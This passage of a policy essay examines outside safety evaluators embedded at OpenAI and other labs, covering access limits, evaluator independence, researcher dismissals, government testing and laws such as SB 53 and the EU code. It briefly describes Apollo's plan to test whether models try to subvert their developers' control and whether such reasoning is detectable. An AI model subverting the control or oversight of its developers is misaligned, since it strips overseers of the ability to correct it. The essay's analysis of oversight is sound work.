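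That ban matters more than the other restrictions because the case for placing evaluators inside companies rests largely on the risk from models that outsiders never see. The public will learn nothing about those models from Transluce's report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can decide whether to act on it but is part of the organisation being assessed.

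Evaluators also face limits on what they can learn from staff and publish. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what to ask about.

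OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The point about standards is fair, although the open letter had proposed some standards two months earlier. The pilot clearly falls short of those standards on access, and its ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with the letter's third condition. The pilot does better on the second condition because it brings in several organisations with different expertise.

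The first public dispute came within three weeks, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to widen the access later, so both sides may be describing the same offer accurately.

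The scope matters because Apollo set out to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single counterexample in one part of one training run could refute some of these claims, but finding none there would not confirm any of them. Nightingale's memo similarly describes the access as "insufficient to assess the claims".

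Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had also said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible assessment. Apollo went ahead after OpenAI agreed that it could explain the pilot's limits publicly. That right has already been useful, because the public heard about the problem in December instead of reading a vague caveat in a final report the following spring. The public might never have heard about it if the pilot had allowed a silent exit, as METR's earlier exercise did.

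### Three dismissals

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them what they are missing, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made such conversations harder. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the dispute. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

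CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's claim that the three broke its rules for handling such information. OpenAI later said that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", that it had investigated before making its decision, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied mishandling anything. In an open letter to the company's safety bodies, they wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI".

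Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what permission they had. Any company would dismiss staff who gave away valuable secrets, but a company that wanted to discourage awkward conversations could give the same explanation. The known facts don't prove that self-policing is dangerous, although Koch (2026), a supporter of AI whistleblowers, treats the case as proof in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

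Whoever is right, an OpenAI researcher who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with a safety organisation will probably be careful around evaluators from another one, even with the company's permission to talk. The open letter's fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees they interview. A written list of subjects that any employee may discuss with evaluators would help, and would place little burden on OpenAI.

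### Access is not independence

An employee of an AI company can have nearly complete access but no independence, while a university researcher with an API account may be completely independent but have very little access. The companies' promises covered both, but the public debate has been mostly about access, perhaps because it is easier to see whether evaluators have access than whether they have softened their findings.

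Evaluators may have access to evidence that their readers cannot check. When Buolamwini and Gebru published their error rates, other researchers could collect similar photographs and check the results. When METR writes that redacted material supports its estimate, readers are relying on METR's testimony. That testimony may be careful and excellent, and it is certainly worth more than the company's own word, but it is closer to an expert witness's opinion than to a published experiment. Its value therefore depends heavily on METR's independence.

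Payment is the most familiar threat to independence, and METR and Transluce took no payment. Free computing creates a milder form of dependence, because an evaluator who had to pay for it could do much less work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a business that its host might one day buy still has less reason than a charity to embarrass that host.

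The prospect of being invited back may affect evaluators' independence more than money does. Transluce intends to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI before its evaluators began working inside the company. These relationships are useful because evaluators who know a company's systems waste less time, but they also let the company decide, after reading each report, whether the evaluator can write another. METR's admissions in the Frontier Risk Report, and again after the August investigation, suggest that this affects wording and emphasis even when nobody has asked for a change.

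Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company they audit also hires them. One partial remedy in auditing is to have someone else choose the auditor. A regulator or a common fund could likewise assign evaluators to AI companies, which could object only on grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. Evaluators would then have little reason to please the host company, although they might still want to please whoever assigned them.

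### Governments and the law

Government evaluators don't need a company's money, and a law could give them access that a company can't withdraw. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have relied on voluntary agreements with companies. The US centre is part of NIST, the agency that scored DARPA's speech tests. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, criticised how such testing was working.

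A government evaluator's independence is vulnerable in a different way, to political pressure. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to an administration with its own views on how much to regulate AI. If, as Koch argues, the White House prefers companies to police themselves, the centre may not be in a good position to publish a finding that suggests they can't. NIST could evaluate speech recognition neutrally partly because presidents had no interest in which laboratory had the lowest word error rate.

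According to Faisal, OpenAI says the American government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and argues that companies should invite outside organisations to do it. OpenAI may well be right about the government's present staff, but that is a better reason for the government to hire people than to let OpenAI choose its evaluators.

Existing laws require more disclosure than access. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require any outside participation. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their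 internal use of models, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing certain safety staff who report dangers. The provision on internal use is valuable because it covers unreleased models, but the company writes the summaries and they go to officials.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It is voluntary, and signing it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The code also asks signatories to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against those evaluators for publishing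 what they find.

So the fourth step of the argument need not hold. In Europe, a company that has signed the code cannot simply refuse all outside testing of its most capable models. But neither text gives outsiders the right to demand access, choose which training run to examine and publish the results. As of late 2026, evaluators still see only what companies agree to show them, especially for internal models.

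### Where universities fit

None of OpenAI's four partners is a university. Academics helped write the rules, since about 20 of the open letter's listed signatories are professors, but few academics do the evaluation work inside the companies.

The terms of these placements can be harder for academics than for non-profits such as METR. A doctoral student who spent four months inside OpenAI might have nothing to put in a thesis because the best results concerned an internal-only model. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" to guard against conflicts of interest, but a professor whose students expect jobs at AI companies has a different kind of conflict. Non-profits can also assign several people to one question for months without asking them to teach.

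Universities can still check companies' disclosures from outside. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on whether it explains how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI's documentation names broad sources, such as public information from the internet and material from partners, but doesn't say how it obtained them. Outside scorers can identify such omissions without special access, but they can't supply the missing information.

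A few insiders and many outsiders are good at finding different things. Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000. A thousand outsiders who each had 300 conversations with the model would encounter it about 30 times. Six insiders who each read 100 transcripts every working day for four months would read about 50,000 and encounter it about five times. The outsiders would also bring more languages and more unusual ideas about what to try. But if the fault appears only when the company uses the model to train its successor, outsiders will never encounter it, however many there are.

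Insiders are also easier to mislead as a group. If a company shows six people the wrong training run, all six will make the same mistake, whereas a thousand outsiders don't depend on one contact at the company. But outsiders can spend months testing a released model while the company runs a more dangerous one internally. Whether insiders or outsiders are the better check therefore depends on where the risk is, and the companies' promises in September suggest they think a growing share of it is inside the companies.

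Academics could take part without working inside the company. A small panel of professors with no ties to it could read an evaluator's unredacted report and publish only a judgement on whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Physicists at CERN already do something similar when members of rival collaborations referee each other's papers. In METR's study of Anthropic, such a panel could have told the public whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion of "about twice as fast", and the company would have had to trust only a few more people with its secrets.
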